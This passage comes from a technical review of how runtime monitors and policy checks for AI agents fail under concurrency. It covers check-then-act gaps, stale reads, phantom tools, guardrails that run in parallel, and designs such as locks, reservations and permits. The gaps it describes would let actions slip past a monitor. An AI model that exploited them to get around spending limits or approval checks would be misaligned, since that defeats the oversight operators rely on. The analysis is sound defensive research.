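A fingerprint of the system's state could be used to close the gap. In another test, the artifacts also contained one, and the executor rejected all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. If the executor compared the fingerprint with the current state and made the payment in the same step, B's payment would fail once A had paid. Fatmi's rules for how long an artifact remains valid don't require this comparison.

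### Classifying existing policy engines

Fernandez applies his distinction to widely used access control systems. Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles, such as "editor", and roles to users. Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are policy engines, programs that receive a description of a request and return a decision. AWS IAM manages permissions in Amazon's cloud. Kubernetes admission webhooks are programs that a cluster calls before it stores a new or changed object. The table shows how he classifies each system and what the classification depends on.

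| Mechanism | Class according to Fernandez | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| RBAC | Split | Whether the system that executes the action checks the role in the same step |
| OPA, Cedar | Split | Whether the calling application puts the decision and the action inside one lock or serializable transaction |
| AWS IAM | Split | How each cloud service orders its permission check and its write |
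| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Partially atomic | Whether the policy concerns only the object in the request or also other objects |

The classification of OPA and Cedar describes how they are usually deployed. Neither engine executes actions, so the application determines whether the check and the action are atomic. An application that queries OPA about a payment and then pays is split. If it holds a lock on the account during both steps, it can be atomic with the same engine and policy. Fernandez accepts this in his discussion of hybrid designs, where he places the responsibility on the software around the engine, but his table obscures it by labeling OPA itself as split.

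RBAC is even less tied to one arrangement, because products implement it in different ways. In Fernandez's example, an agent loses its editor role after the check but before the write. That can happen if the application looks up the role and then writes. A database could instead check the role in the same transaction as the write.

The evidence on AWS IAM is the weakest. Fernandez describes an agent writing to S3, Amazon's storage service, while another process changes the permissions. He assumes that S3 relies on an earlier decision when it carries out the write, but he cites no documentation or test showing when S3 evaluates permissions. One of his two examples of an authorization call is IAM's policy simulator, a tool for testing policies. The failure he describes is possible if the check and the write are separate, but he doesn't establish that they are.

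He treats Kubernetes more carefully, dividing the state into a local part (the object being created or changed) and a global part (everything else in the cluster). He considers the webhook's decision and the storing of one object "reasonably coupled", so a rule about that object alone is fairly safe, but a rule about a quota shared by many objects is not, because other requests can change the quota or its use after the decision.

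Whether an action breaks a rule depends on when its effect occurs. In Fernandez's example, someone lowers the quota after the webhook has approved a Pod (a group of containers) but before the cluster assigns it to a machine. If the quota limits which Pods the cluster may create, and the cluster stored the Pod before the change, creating it did not break the rule. But if the quota limits what may run, assigning the Pod to a machine did.

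### The Agent Control Protocol

Of the systems in his table, Fernandez classes only his own as fully atomic. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) specifies a monitor that gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the type of action, the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent history. At the standard setting, the monitor approves requests that score up to 39, escalates those that score from 40 to 69 and denies the rest. It records every decision in a ledger, a log that allows additions but no changes. An agent whose request is approved receives an execution token, which is a short-lived, single-use permission.

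In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez claims that the protocol issues and consumes the token in the same ledger operation, so the action takes effect in the state that the monitor checked. But in the protocol's specification, the monitor issues the token, and the target system consumes it later and then notifies the monitor. The ledger records issuance and consumption in separate entries, and the account can change between them. Fernandez even calls the separation of authorization from execution a core principle of the protocol.

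He argues for atomicity in the specification by assuming that the ledger is serializable and that issuing a permission and recording it either both succeed or both fail. If both assumptions hold, reading the ledger, reaching a decision and updating the ledger form one step.

The payment is not part of that step. In the general theory, T changes the state by executing the action. In the protocol's version, T only adds a ledger entry to the state and updates the risk information. Fernandez's corollary is therefore that every approved action is admissible "at evaluation time". Any split system with a correct monitor offers the same guarantee, and the main argument of *Atomic Decision Boundaries* is that this guarantee is not enough.

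Fernandez's published wrapper for LangChain, a framework for building agents, has the same gap. It sends a request to the monitor, waits for "APPROVED" and then runs the tool. It doesn't use an execution token or hold a lock while the tool runs. An application that calls OPA before acting follows the same sequence.

The wrapper also doesn't send payment amounts to the monitor. In a demonstration with a language model, the monitor denied a $50 transfer to a savings account along with two $9,999 transfers that an attacker had induced. All three received a score of 80, because the score depended on the action type and account class. A monitor that receives only this information can't enforce a $100 limit, however well its steps are timed.

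Even the ledger's atomicity depends on the implementation. The specification's code evaluates a request, then adds it to the agent's history through separate calls. This is harmless in the compliance tests, which run one step at a time. But if two requests run concurrently without a transaction around the whole sequence, both can be evaluated against the same history. Fernandez acknowledges that atomicity fails if the database offers only read-committed isolation, under which committed data that a transaction has read can change before the transaction finishes.

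The protocol is therefore atomic with respect to its own ledger if both assumptions hold. This is enough for a rule about approvals, such as a maximum number per agent per hour, because the effect being limited is the recording of an approval. To enforce the $100 limit, the ledger would also have to hold the shared total and set aside $60 with each approval, and every payment would have to go through the ledger. Alternatively, the payment system could accept the token, recheck the total and pay in one step.

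The current version does neither. It keeps a separate history for each agent and leaves coordination between agents to other software. In one of Fernandez's experiments, several agents made identical requests for a shared resource, and the monitor approved two from each agent before it began to escalate. If A and B made their $60 payments under those conditions, the monitor would approve two from each, for a total of $240, even if the requests arrived one at a time.

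## How interleavings break enforcement in agent systems

Agents that share data can break policies in several ways besides the overspending in schedule 2. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint, formally defines four such faults. It models an agent's work as a series of operations, each with three phases. In the read phase, the agent reads some stored values, called cells, and the list of tools available to it. In the generation phase, the language model works out what to do. In the write phase, all the operation's changes to the shared store commit at once. A log records the operations in the order they commit, and its length serves as the clock, so time advances by one at each commit.

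### Lost updates

A lost update occurs when two agents read the same value, each calculates a new value from it, and the later write erases the earlier one. In the six schedules, the software added each payment to the total, so the total was accurate even after the agents had overspent. Suppose it instead writes back a total that it calculated earlier:

1. A and B both read a total of $0.
2. A pays $60 and writes a total of $60.
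3. B pays $60 and writes a total of $60.

The company has now spent $120, but its records show $60. This error remains after the interleaved requests finish, so if an agent asks for another $40 the next day, when nothing else is running, the monitor approves it and spending reaches $160.

Khan reproduced a lost update from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance. Its users could see a to-do list while the agents were working, but the list vanished when the run finished. The application uses LangGraph, a framework in which agents and other components share named fields. By default, a new value for a field replaces the old one, so the list was erased when a component late in the run sent an empty value for it. In Khan's reproduction, two items disappeared, but both survived once the field had a reducer, a function that merges new values with old ones. The repair then clashed with another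 component that declared the same field with a different type.

The deer-flow case is weaker evidence about interleavings than it appears, because the loss did not depend on unlucky timing. The component that erased the list ran after the list existed, in the application's normal order.

Khan's test of Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory, is closer to the problem of the shared account. In each of six rounds, four agents simultaneously received a request to read a shared plan and append a step to it. Of the 24 steps, 18 disappeared without an error, leaving an average of one per round.

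### Stale generation

Stale generation means that the model reasons from data that another agent changes before the operation commits. Khan's definition involves two operations, i and j, by different agents, and a cell c that i reads and j writes. The fault occurs if

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

and the value that i read from c differs from the value that j wrote to it.

Khan wrote the definition in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, and used its model checker, TLC, to look for a history that satisfies it. With two agents and one empty cell, TLC found one with five states:

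| State | Latest step | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the cell is empty | 0 |
| 2 | Agent 2 reads the empty cell and starts generating | 0 |
| 3 | Agent 1 starts its own operation | 0 |
| 4 | Agent 1 commits the value v₁ to the cell | 1 |
| 5 | Agent 2 commits an operation based on the empty cell | 2 |

Agent 2 read at time 0, agent 1 wrote at time 1, and agent 2 committed at time 2. The empty value that agent 2 read also differs from v₁, so the history satisfies the definition. Adding agents or cells doesn't remove the fault, because the extra ones can stay idle while the same five states occur.

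Agent 2's read was accurate when it happened, so Khan uses the same kind of history to show that a correct snapshot at the start of generation is not enough. What the agent read must also stay unchanged until the commit.

If the cell holds the company's total, the five states match schedule 4, one of the four in which the agents overspend. But the definition doesn't mention any policy, so it also covers stale readings that leave the total within the limit. It even covers a case in which A's supplier refunds the $60 before B pays, because B's reading differs from a value written in between. A count of stale generations can therefore overstate the number of broken limits.

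The definition can also miss a fault if the log leaves out part of what an agent relied on. In the canary incident, agent A worked from a list of services that didn't include agent B's canary. This is stale generation if the list counts as a cell. If only the individual services count, A never read the object that B created, so the definition doesn't apply.

### Phantom tools

An operation has a phantom tool if the tool it plans to use was available when the agent read the list but is no longer available at the commit. In TLC's four-state counterexample, two tools are available, an agent reads the list and chooses the first, someone removes that tool, and the agent commits without changing its choice.

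Interleaving can break a policy that agents may use only tools the company currently approves. Suppose agent A chooses a card-payment tool, but before A's payment runs, the company withdraws the tool because of fraud at the provider. If the company has closed its connection to the provider, the payment fails and the policy holds. If it has only deleted the tool's name from the approved list, the payment goes through unless the software that executes the call checks the list again.

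Khan's definition compares names, so it misses a tool that changes its behaviour under the same name. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes this weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that agents use to find and call tools. A client that validates a tool's declared behaviour only when it discovers the tool can't detect a later change.

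### Cascades from an aborted action

A cascade occurs when one operation depends on another that the system later aborts, but the dependent operation stands. Suppose the shared account's limit is part of the stored data:

1. Agent A raises the limit from $100 to $200, subject to a manager's approval.
2. Agent B reads the new limit and pays $150.
3. The manager rejects the increase, and the software restores the limit of $100.

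B's payment was within the recorded limit when it took effect, so admissibility at commit doesn't prevent it if the state contains only the limit. The payment breaks a different policy, that agents may spend only from a budget with final approval. To enforce that policy, the state must also record that the increase is provisional. Database systems can abort B's operation along with A's, but undoing the database record doesn't recover the $150.

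Khan ran this kind of workload for 200 sessions with each of three models, using a planner, an executor that acted on the plan, and a supervisor that could retract the plan afterwards. The supervisor retracted no plans with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2. Without protection, all 120 retractions left a cascade, which was inevitable because the executor always read the plan first. The difference between models is more informative, because it means the choice of model can greatly affect how often agents withdraw work that others have already used.

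### Reordered effects

Even a single agent can cause reordered effects, where an operation issues two or more writes and they take effect in a different order. Suppose a policy requires every payment to have a ledger entry before the money leaves. An agent asks the software to write the entry and then pay, but the payment finishes first. If writing the entry then fails, the money has left without a ledger entry.

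Khan demonstrated the fault in ToolNode, the LangGraph component that executes an agent's tool calls. When a model requests several calls in one turn, ToolNode starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave models a task with five steps: create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several steps together in all 30 turns, and the effects were out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 did so in three of 30 turns, and the effects were out of order in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time, so the fault did not occur.

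Khan used the real framework and real requests from the models, but simulated the tools and their delays. The order was always correct when all the tools took equally long. The 22 failures therefore show that ToolNode allows reordering, but they don't measure how often it would happen with a company's own tools.

The fault is also hard to find afterwards. In all 33 turns with several calls, ToolNode returned the results in the order the model requested them, so a transcript would list live traffic as starting last even if it had started before the database existed. A monitor that treats a step as done once approved would make the same mistake.

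### Policy updates in mid-action

A policy can change after the monitor checks an action but before the action takes effect. For example, the monitor approves a $60 payment under a $100 limit, an administrator lowers the limit to $50, and the payment then goes out. If the new limit applies from the moment the administrator saves it, the payment violates the policy.

Khan's catalogue does not list this fault separately, but the fault counts as stale generation if we treat the policy as a cell that the operation reads and the administrator as another agent. A log that records only business data would not show the fault.

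Updating several rules at once can cause a worse problem, because the monitor may combine old and new rules. Suppose the old policy limits total spending to $100 and requires a manager's approval for payments above $50. The new policy raises the limit to $200 but requires approval for payments above $20. The company has spent $80, and an agent requests a $50 payment. The old policy forbids the payment because the total would reach $130, and the new one requires approval. But if the monitor reads the new limit and the old approval threshold, it allows the payment without approval. To prevent this, the monitor must read all the rules from one version of the policy, and that version must still be in force when the payment is made.

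An agent can also keep a permission after the subtask that needed it has ended. Rashidi describes PORTICO, an access-control system designed to address this "lingering authority" by issuing temporary permissions and withdrawing them when the subtask finishes. Rashidi attributes both this problem and stale checks to software that checks authorization once and then relies on the result indefinitely.

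### Checks that run beside the agent

Each check so far has come before the effect, but some frameworks also let an agent start work while a check is still running. OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Guardrails and human review*, describes both arrangements for its guardrails, which are checks that can stop a run. It recommends blocking guardrails when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel guardrails when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work", which the system may have to discard.

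If the agent can make payments during that work, the effect can come before the verdict:

1. A message asks for a $60 payment, and the guardrail and the agent start at the same time.
2. After one second, the agent pays.
3. After two seconds, the guardrail identifies the message as fraudulent and stops the run.

This breaks a ban on payments for fraudulent requests even though the guardrail's verdict is correct and no data has changed. Running the check in parallel is reasonable as long as the agent only reads or drafts text, because the software can discard the results. The agent has to wait for the verdict before it makes a payment.

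OpenAI's software gives developers two ways to make a tool call wait. They can attach a guardrail to the tool, such as one that blocks calls containing secrets, or require approval, which pauses the run before a sensitive action such as cancelling an order. But according to OpenAI, tool guardrails apply only to functions that developers define themselves, not to the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or changing code, which can have some of the most serious effects.

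A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the same order of events. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the program asks whether to trust it. Rashidi reports that versions before 1.0.111 could execute the project's code before the user accepted. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

### Tests of tasks and browser agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in language-model agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They labelled 56 of these tasks as vulnerable because one tool call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. A task could receive this label without a fault having occurred.

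They tested three defences. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one removed the model's processing time between them and cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

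With all three defences, the share of executed task runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of the 66 tasks to about five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12% of runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. They may have counted with their automatic monitor. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, they missed most of the vulnerable runs, with or without the defences.

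In a later study, *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents and caused actual failures by changing the data while agents were working. A fault occurs if the page changes after the agent has chosen an action, so that the action applies to a different target or value. In one case, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The price is $500 when the agent reads the page but rises to $700 while the agent plans, and the agent buys the ticket anyway.

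The benchmark has nine constructed cases and five on real websites. Seven agents failed all 14. The other three identify buttons and links by their place in the page's structure instead of their position on the screen, so they withstood cases where an advertisement or pop-up moved into the way. They still failed when a price or stock level changed.

These results show that the agents can fail in this way but do not measure how often they fail in ordinary use, because the constructed pages changed on schedules designed to expose the fault. In two of the 14 cases, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to exclude bots) expires before the agent submits it. These cases concern liveness more than safety, because the site rejects the attempt and nothing forbidden happens, but the agent may never finish its task.

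Jiang and colleagues also tested defences on one of the agents. A warning in the prompt about page changes made no measurable difference. Software that checked for changes immediately before each action prevented the fault in all ten runs of each of the 14 cases. This left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. The software checks only the page, so it can't detect a price that has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the screen.

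### How common the failures are

In Khan's tests, the rate of stale generation depended strongly on the task. In a workload designed to force the fault, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote to it, and stale generation occurred in all 100 sessions. In a workload designed to suppress it, an executor worked from a planner's finished plan, and stale generation occurred in one session out of 100. In the third, a reporter filed a support ticket, a triager set its priority and an engineer resolved it, and the rate was 35%. Khan doesn't present any of these rates as an estimate for deployed systems.

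Many of these stale readings did not affect the agents' decisions. Khan gave agents the current value and compared their decisions with the originals. The engineer's decision changed in 18 of 33 cases. In the editing workload, the reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the editor's in none of 100, so only about 30% of the stale generations affected a decision.

Khan also built six scenarios modelled on public templates for agent systems. Five had no shared data that agents could change, and none of their 500 sessions had the fault. In the sixth, agents shared a workspace, and 90 of 100 sessions had the fault. That figure may be too high. In Khan's published example, an executor reads a task description and a planner later rewords it. The definition requires the executor to commit something after the rewording, but Khan doesn't say that it did. The scheduler also made the agents take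 turns, so some of the 90 sessions may contain only ordinary updates between turns.

In contrast, Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs. These were the runs that Khan could convert into a suitable format from MAST, a public collection of 1,242 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. With 95% confidence, the rate for runs like these is below about 0.6%. Few of the 600 had agents reading and writing the same data in the order that stale generation requires, so Khan concludes that it occurs only in certain architectures.

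This conflicts with part of the argument by Yang and colleagues, who map agent failures onto database anomalies. Besides stale reads and lost updates, they describe stale corrections, in which one agent starts on a plan before another agent's correction reaches it, and agents that act on outdated messages. They attribute the failures that MAST classifies as misalignment between agents, 36.9% of the total, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan's search doesn't support that attribution, but it doesn't fully refute it either, because it left out more than half of the runs and tracked reads and writes by tools, not late messages.

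Yang and colleagues have better evidence from CAID, a system in which several agents write code. When each agent had a separate copy of the code, with a check when merging, the system succeeded on 63.3% of tasks. Without separate copies, it succeeded on 55.5%, slightly less than a single agent's 57.2%. Uncontrolled sharing can therefore cancel the benefit of adding agents, although a failed coding task does not necessarily mean that a policy was violated.

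Khan attributes the lack of stale generation in the deployed frameworks LangGraph and Letta to the model receiving current data at each generation step. This explanation is also incomplete, because the data can still change while the model is generating, as in the five-state counterexample. The 18 lost steps in Letta show that agents did overwrite each other's work. Those were also stale generations only if the model, rather than the tool that wrote the step, made the outdated reading.

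Lost updates are easier to find in practice. LangGraph stops with an error if two components write the same field in one step and the field has no reducer. Khan found 34 outside projects whose developers mentioned this error in public reports or code changes. The framework caught these conflicts before any update was lost. The count therefore shows that developers build systems with conflicting writes, but it excludes updates lost without an error.

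Ordinary web shops have similar problems. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, recorded how 12 popular e-commerce applications used their databases and worked out which requests could interleave harmfully. They confirmed 22 attacks, including some that, like the $100 problem, let a user spend more than the balance on a gift card.

A search of recorded runs, like a test, covers only the orders that occurred. Khan's analysis of 16 common arrangements of agents is closer to the web-shop study. In six of them, one agent can read a field in the same step that another writes it. When Khan ran these six with agents acting at the same time, stale generation occurred in all 20 trials of each, with all three models tested. It never occurred in the other ten.

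## Designs that join the check to the effect

### Locks

The simplest way to keep B's steps out of the gap between A's check and A's payment is a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. On the shared account it works like this:

1. A asks for $60, and the monitor takes the lock on the account.
2. The monitor reads a total of $0 and approves the payment.
3. The software pays, records a total of $60 and releases the lock.
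4. The monitor takes the lock for B's request, reads $60 and refuses.

Only schedules 1 and 6 remain possible. The cost is small, since B waits only while A's payment goes through.

This lock protects the limit, but the information an agent used to decide on a payment can still change before it pays. To make each agent's whole task serializable, the lock has to last from the agent's first read to its last write, including the time the model spends thinking. The standard method is two-phase locking, in which a transaction takes a shared lock before it reads something and an exclusive lock before it writes, and keeps its locks until it finishes. Other readers can hold a shared lock at the same time, but no one else can write. If A reads the account and then thinks for two minutes, B can't change the account during that time. An agent that searches a whole code repository before it acts can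 stop everyone else from editing any of it.

Long locks also lead to deadlock. Suppose A and B both look up the total before deciding what to buy, so each holds a shared lock on it. Each then needs an exclusive lock to pay, so A waits for B to release its shared lock while B waits for A. The system has to abort one of them, undo its writes and restart it, but it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

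Lyu and colleagues tested two-phase locking on their ten workloads of competing agents. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and on average finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after the other. In the canary incident, both agents began by reading widely and deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system aborted B, which restarted and then had to wait for A to finish. The run ended correctly after 53.1 seconds, but running the agents in turn took only 50.2 seconds.

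### Optimistic commit

Optimistic commit lets agents work without waiting and checks for conflicts when they commit. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change.

1. The monitor reads the total for A and for B, and notes both times that the account is at version 17.
2. Both agents plan their purchases.
3. A commits. In one step, the database confirms that the account is still at version 17, adds $60 and sets the version to 18.
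4. B tries to commit. The database finds version 18 and rejects the change.
5. B starts again from a total of $60.

The payment must be sent after the commit, because the database can reject B's entry but can't take back a payment. The method therefore can't be used for tasks such as repairing a live cluster, where the agent can't hold back its changes until a commit.

The other drawback is repeated work. In the trials by Lyu and colleagues, optimistic commit aborted an agent an average of 0.95 times per trial. The runs were slightly slower than running the agents in turn (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes and its provider bills for. In the canary incident, B had listed the entire cluster, so A's repairs invalidated what B had read. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

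Khan reports much lower overhead. Snapshot-based commit used about 8% more tokens on the planner-and-executor workload, and a comparison between separate sessions found no clear difference on any workload. On the support-ticket workload, locking used about 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o and 2.2 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Khan gives 2.3 as the upper bound). It added almost none on the other two workloads.

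These low figures partly reflect lost work. When operations conflict, Khan's locking software silently drops one of them, and the snapshot version aborts it. In 700 scripted runs, locking dropped 40.7% of operations and snapshot commit aborted 20.7%. In the editing workload, both discarded the reviewer's commit in every session, so the finding of no extra overhead there excludes the work of redoing the review.

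A later experiment did count the repeated work. Over 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, Khan varied how many agents competed and fitted this line:

extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × (share of commits aborted)

Each abort therefore requires about one extra generation. If one commit in ten aborts, the company pays about 11% more, and if half abort, about 54% more. This explains much of the difference between the two sets of results, because Lyu and colleagues tested only tasks they had paired to collide, and each abort discarded a whole task. A company can estimate its own cost by measuring how often its agents' commits abort.

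Checking at commit can also miss an agent that commits nothing. Under snapshot commit, 3% of Khan's support-ticket sessions still had stale generation. In these sessions, the triager read the first version of a ticket and passed on its judgement without writing to the store. The reporter then revised the ticket. The triager had nothing to commit, so the software never checked the version the triager had read.

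### What the commit should check

A version number changes with every edit, even one that doesn't affect the total. If an accountant adds a note to the account after B reads it but before B pays, the version moves from 17 to 18, and the database rejects B's payment even though the total is still $0. The write can instead include the policy, adding $60 only if the new total would be at most $100. A database can execute this as a single statement, which the note doesn't affect but which still stops B if A has paid.

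In the preprint *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of guarding a write on PostgreSQL. They tested 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, with changes that made the action unsafe and changes that were harmless. Where a method left a gap between check and write, they timed each change to land in it. The table gives the results as shares of each method's 3,520 decisions.

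| Method | Unsafe effects | Needless blocks | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Reject if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Reject if the record's version has changed | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Policy condition inside the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
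| Lock on the record during check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Permission check in another system, then conditional write | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

Of the 3,520 decisions, 1,600 involved a harmless change. The version check blocked 80% of these, and the system-wide check blocked all of them. The record lock completed the most actions because it made the competing change wait until the agent's action was done. The lock covered only the final check and write, which took about half a millisecond, so it avoided the long waits Lyu and colleagues measured.

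The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so they don't estimate how often agents cause harm in practice. In a second experiment, the changes arrived at random. It tested each of the eight methods in 24 settings, for a total of 192 configurations. The settings combined 1, 4 or 16 concurrent writers, four shares of harmless changes, and a thinking time of 0.05 or 0.3 seconds. The next table shows how two of the methods performed with the longer thinking time.

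| Concurrent writers | Unsafe effects without a check, 10% of changes harmless | Needless blocks by the version check, 10% harmless | Needless blocks by the version check, 70% harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 25.8% | 2.2% | 21.2% |
| 16 | 66.0% | 4.8% | 45.5% |

With 16 writers and mostly harmless changes, 77.8% of attempts completed safely under the policy condition, 33.5% under the version check and 3.5% under the system-wide check. A version check is reasonable for records that rarely change, but on a busy record it mostly stops valid work. The problem would be worse for agents that think for a minute instead of 0.3 seconds.

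In the random runs, the separate check allowed unsafe effects in at most 0.2% of attempts in any configuration. It failed in 45.5% of decisions when the change landed in the gap between the check and the effect. Random changes rarely landed there because the gap was so short, and the separate check would probably have passed an ordinary load test.

Putting the policy into the write is the best default of these methods, but it enforces only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. The version check caught three. Neither the version check nor the system-wide check detected the other two, which were changes in a different table. One of these was an exhausted quota, which closely resembles the $100 limit. If the company stores each payment as its own record, a condition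 on that record alone can't enforce a limit on the total.

Checking the other table as part of the write isn't always enough. In all 100 trials of a test that involved deleting files still referenced elsewhere, the extra lookup missed a reference that another transaction was adding. The fault disappeared once deleting a file and adding a reference both had to lock the same record first. This raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. For the account, the equivalent is to keep one running total or to make every payment lock one shared record.

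A version check also needs a trustworthy version number. Some interfaces let the agent state which version it read. Suppose B read version 17 but writes "18" in its request. If A's payment then moves the account to version 18, B's payment passes the check. With three small open models, such errors led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. One of them, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. No unsafe writes occurred when the surrounding software recorded the version itself.

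The message a blocked agent receives affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues studied blocks after which no retry would be safe. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and could read only a possibly outdated copy, but in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. The guard also checks retries, so a better message mainly reduces wasted attempts.

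### Reservations

A conditional write protects the company's record of the total, but the bank makes the payment separately. A reservation covers the time in between. The monitor keeps two amounts, the money already spent and the money it has set aside:

1. A asks for $60. In one step, the monitor checks that spent plus reserved plus $60 is at most $100, and adds $60 to the reserved amount.
2. B asks for $60. The sum would be $120, so the monitor refuses.
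3. The software sends A's payment to the bank, without holding a lock.
4. If the bank confirms, the monitor moves the $60 from reserved to spent in one step. If the payment fails, it returns the $60 to the budget.

The limit holds because the total spent and reserved never exceeds $100, an invariant that can be proved for any number of agents. The monitor needs a lock only for steps 1 and 4, even if a manager takes half an hour to approve the payment in between. Reservations therefore suit agents, which make simple payments during long tasks.

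Reservations can leave money unused. If A reserves $60 and then buys nothing, B was refused unnecessarily. Companies could limit this waste by letting reservations expire, but a careless expiry brings back the original fault. Suppose A's reservation expires after ten minutes while its payment is stuck at the bank. The monitor returns the $60 to the budget, B reserves and pays $60, and then A's payment goes through, bringing the total to $120. An expiry is safe only if the payment cannot go through afterwards, for example because the bank enforces the same deadline.

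If the bank doesn't reply, the monitor can't determine whether the bank has paid, so it has to keep the $60 reserved until the outcome is confirmed. Any retry should carry the same identifier as the first attempt so that the bank can recognise it and avoid paying twice.

A reservation also protects only the amount it sets aside. If an administrator lowers the limit to $50 while A has $60 reserved, the monitor must either honour the reservation or check it again before paying. The company must specify which in its policy. It can also use the same idea to divide a budget between machines in advance.

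### Serialized admission in Mnemosyne

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, a preprint, describe a system that applies this ordering to every action an agent proposes. A single gate decides which proposals become part of a permanent log:

1. The gate reads the proposal, including an identifier that reveals duplicates and a "conflict scope", which names what the action could interfere with.
2. It works out the current state from the log, leaving out entries that later ones have undone or replaced.
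3. It applies the company's rules to the proposal in that state.
4. If two proposals have overlapping scopes, it handles them one at a time or rejects one.
5. It adds the proposal to the log and updates the state in one step, or it records why it refused.

Actions on the outside world go into an outbox, a list of actions that the software carries out after the log entry is final. For the shared account, the gate reserves A's $60 by logging it before the money leaves, then checks B's request against the remaining $40.

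Chang and Geng prove that the result is the same as if the proposals had been admitted one at a time in some order. The proof assumes that adding to the log is atomic and that the declared scopes cover every relevant conflict. The second assumption is easy to violate. The scope here has to be the account, because if A and B each declare only their own supplier, their scopes don't overlap and the gate can approve both payments at once.

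In one test, 80 concurrent proposals competed for a shared capacity, and only 32 were valid. The gate admitted exactly those 32, while two deliberately weaker versions allocated more capacity than existed. In runs of up to 10,000 operations on a local database, throughput was 5.2% to 6.6% lower with the gate than with the same storage without validation. In a separate test, throughput rose up to eight worker processes and then fell by about 60% at 16, so the 5.2% to 6.6% figure can't be used to predict performance at a larger scale.

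Chang and Geng did not evaluate how the system handles timeouts or failed external actions, and a payment system must handle both. If the bank rejects A's payment after the gate has logged it, the company needs another log entry to release the $60.

### Permits for one action in one state

An approval can also take the form of a permit that the software uses up when it carries out the action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, call their permits "effect reservations", although they set no money aside. Each one is tied to an exact action, to the history of actions so far and to a version of the state. If A and B work on the same approved task, two payments could go as follows:

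1. The monitor authorizes A's $60 payment at a total of $0 and issues a permit.
2. It authorizes B's $60 payment in the same state and issues another.
3. A pays. In one step, the software checks A's permit against the current history and state, records the payment and uses up the permit.
4. B tries to pay. Its permit refers to a history without A's payment, so the software refuses it.
5. B applies again, and the monitor refuses because the total is now $60.

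This adds the comparison that Fatmi's permits lack. It also handles policy changes in mid-action, since a new policy version cancels every outstanding permit. But any completed action cancels them too. If A had paid only $10, B would still have had to apply again, although $70 is within the limit. The rule is therefore about as strict as the system-wide check in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, which blocked every harmless change. The rule suits a few agents taking rare and serious actions better than many agents working quickly.

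Permits are one part of a larger design by Zhu and Wang, which is mainly for agents that set themselves new subgoals during a long task. Before a subgoal becomes active, the monitor checks that every sequence of actions it could lead to is within the task that the user approved. If two subgoals are to run side by side, it checks every interleaving of their actions. Two agents with *m* and *n* steps have (*m* + *n*)!/(*m*! *n*!) interleavings, so two steps each give six, as in the six schedules. The implementation can store 256 sequences for one goal, which is enough for five steps each (252 interleavings) but not for six (924).

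The accompanying theorem states that no authorized action takes the task outside what the user approved. It assumes that every effect goes through the monitor, that the software executes exactly the action it checked, and that commits and version changes have one atomic order. An ordinary bank transfer violates the last assumption, because the bank doesn't update the company's records in the same step. The company would have to combine the permit with a reservation, or the bank would have to check the permit itself.

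The monitor prevented every forbidden state in tests on 48 tasks in which the plan had drifted beyond the approved task, and it allowed all 48 matching legitimate tasks to finish. The implementation handles updates one at a time, so these tests don't cover concurrent load. It also treats resources as names on a list, not as amounts, so the $100 limit would have to be written as a set of forbidden states.

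### Compensation

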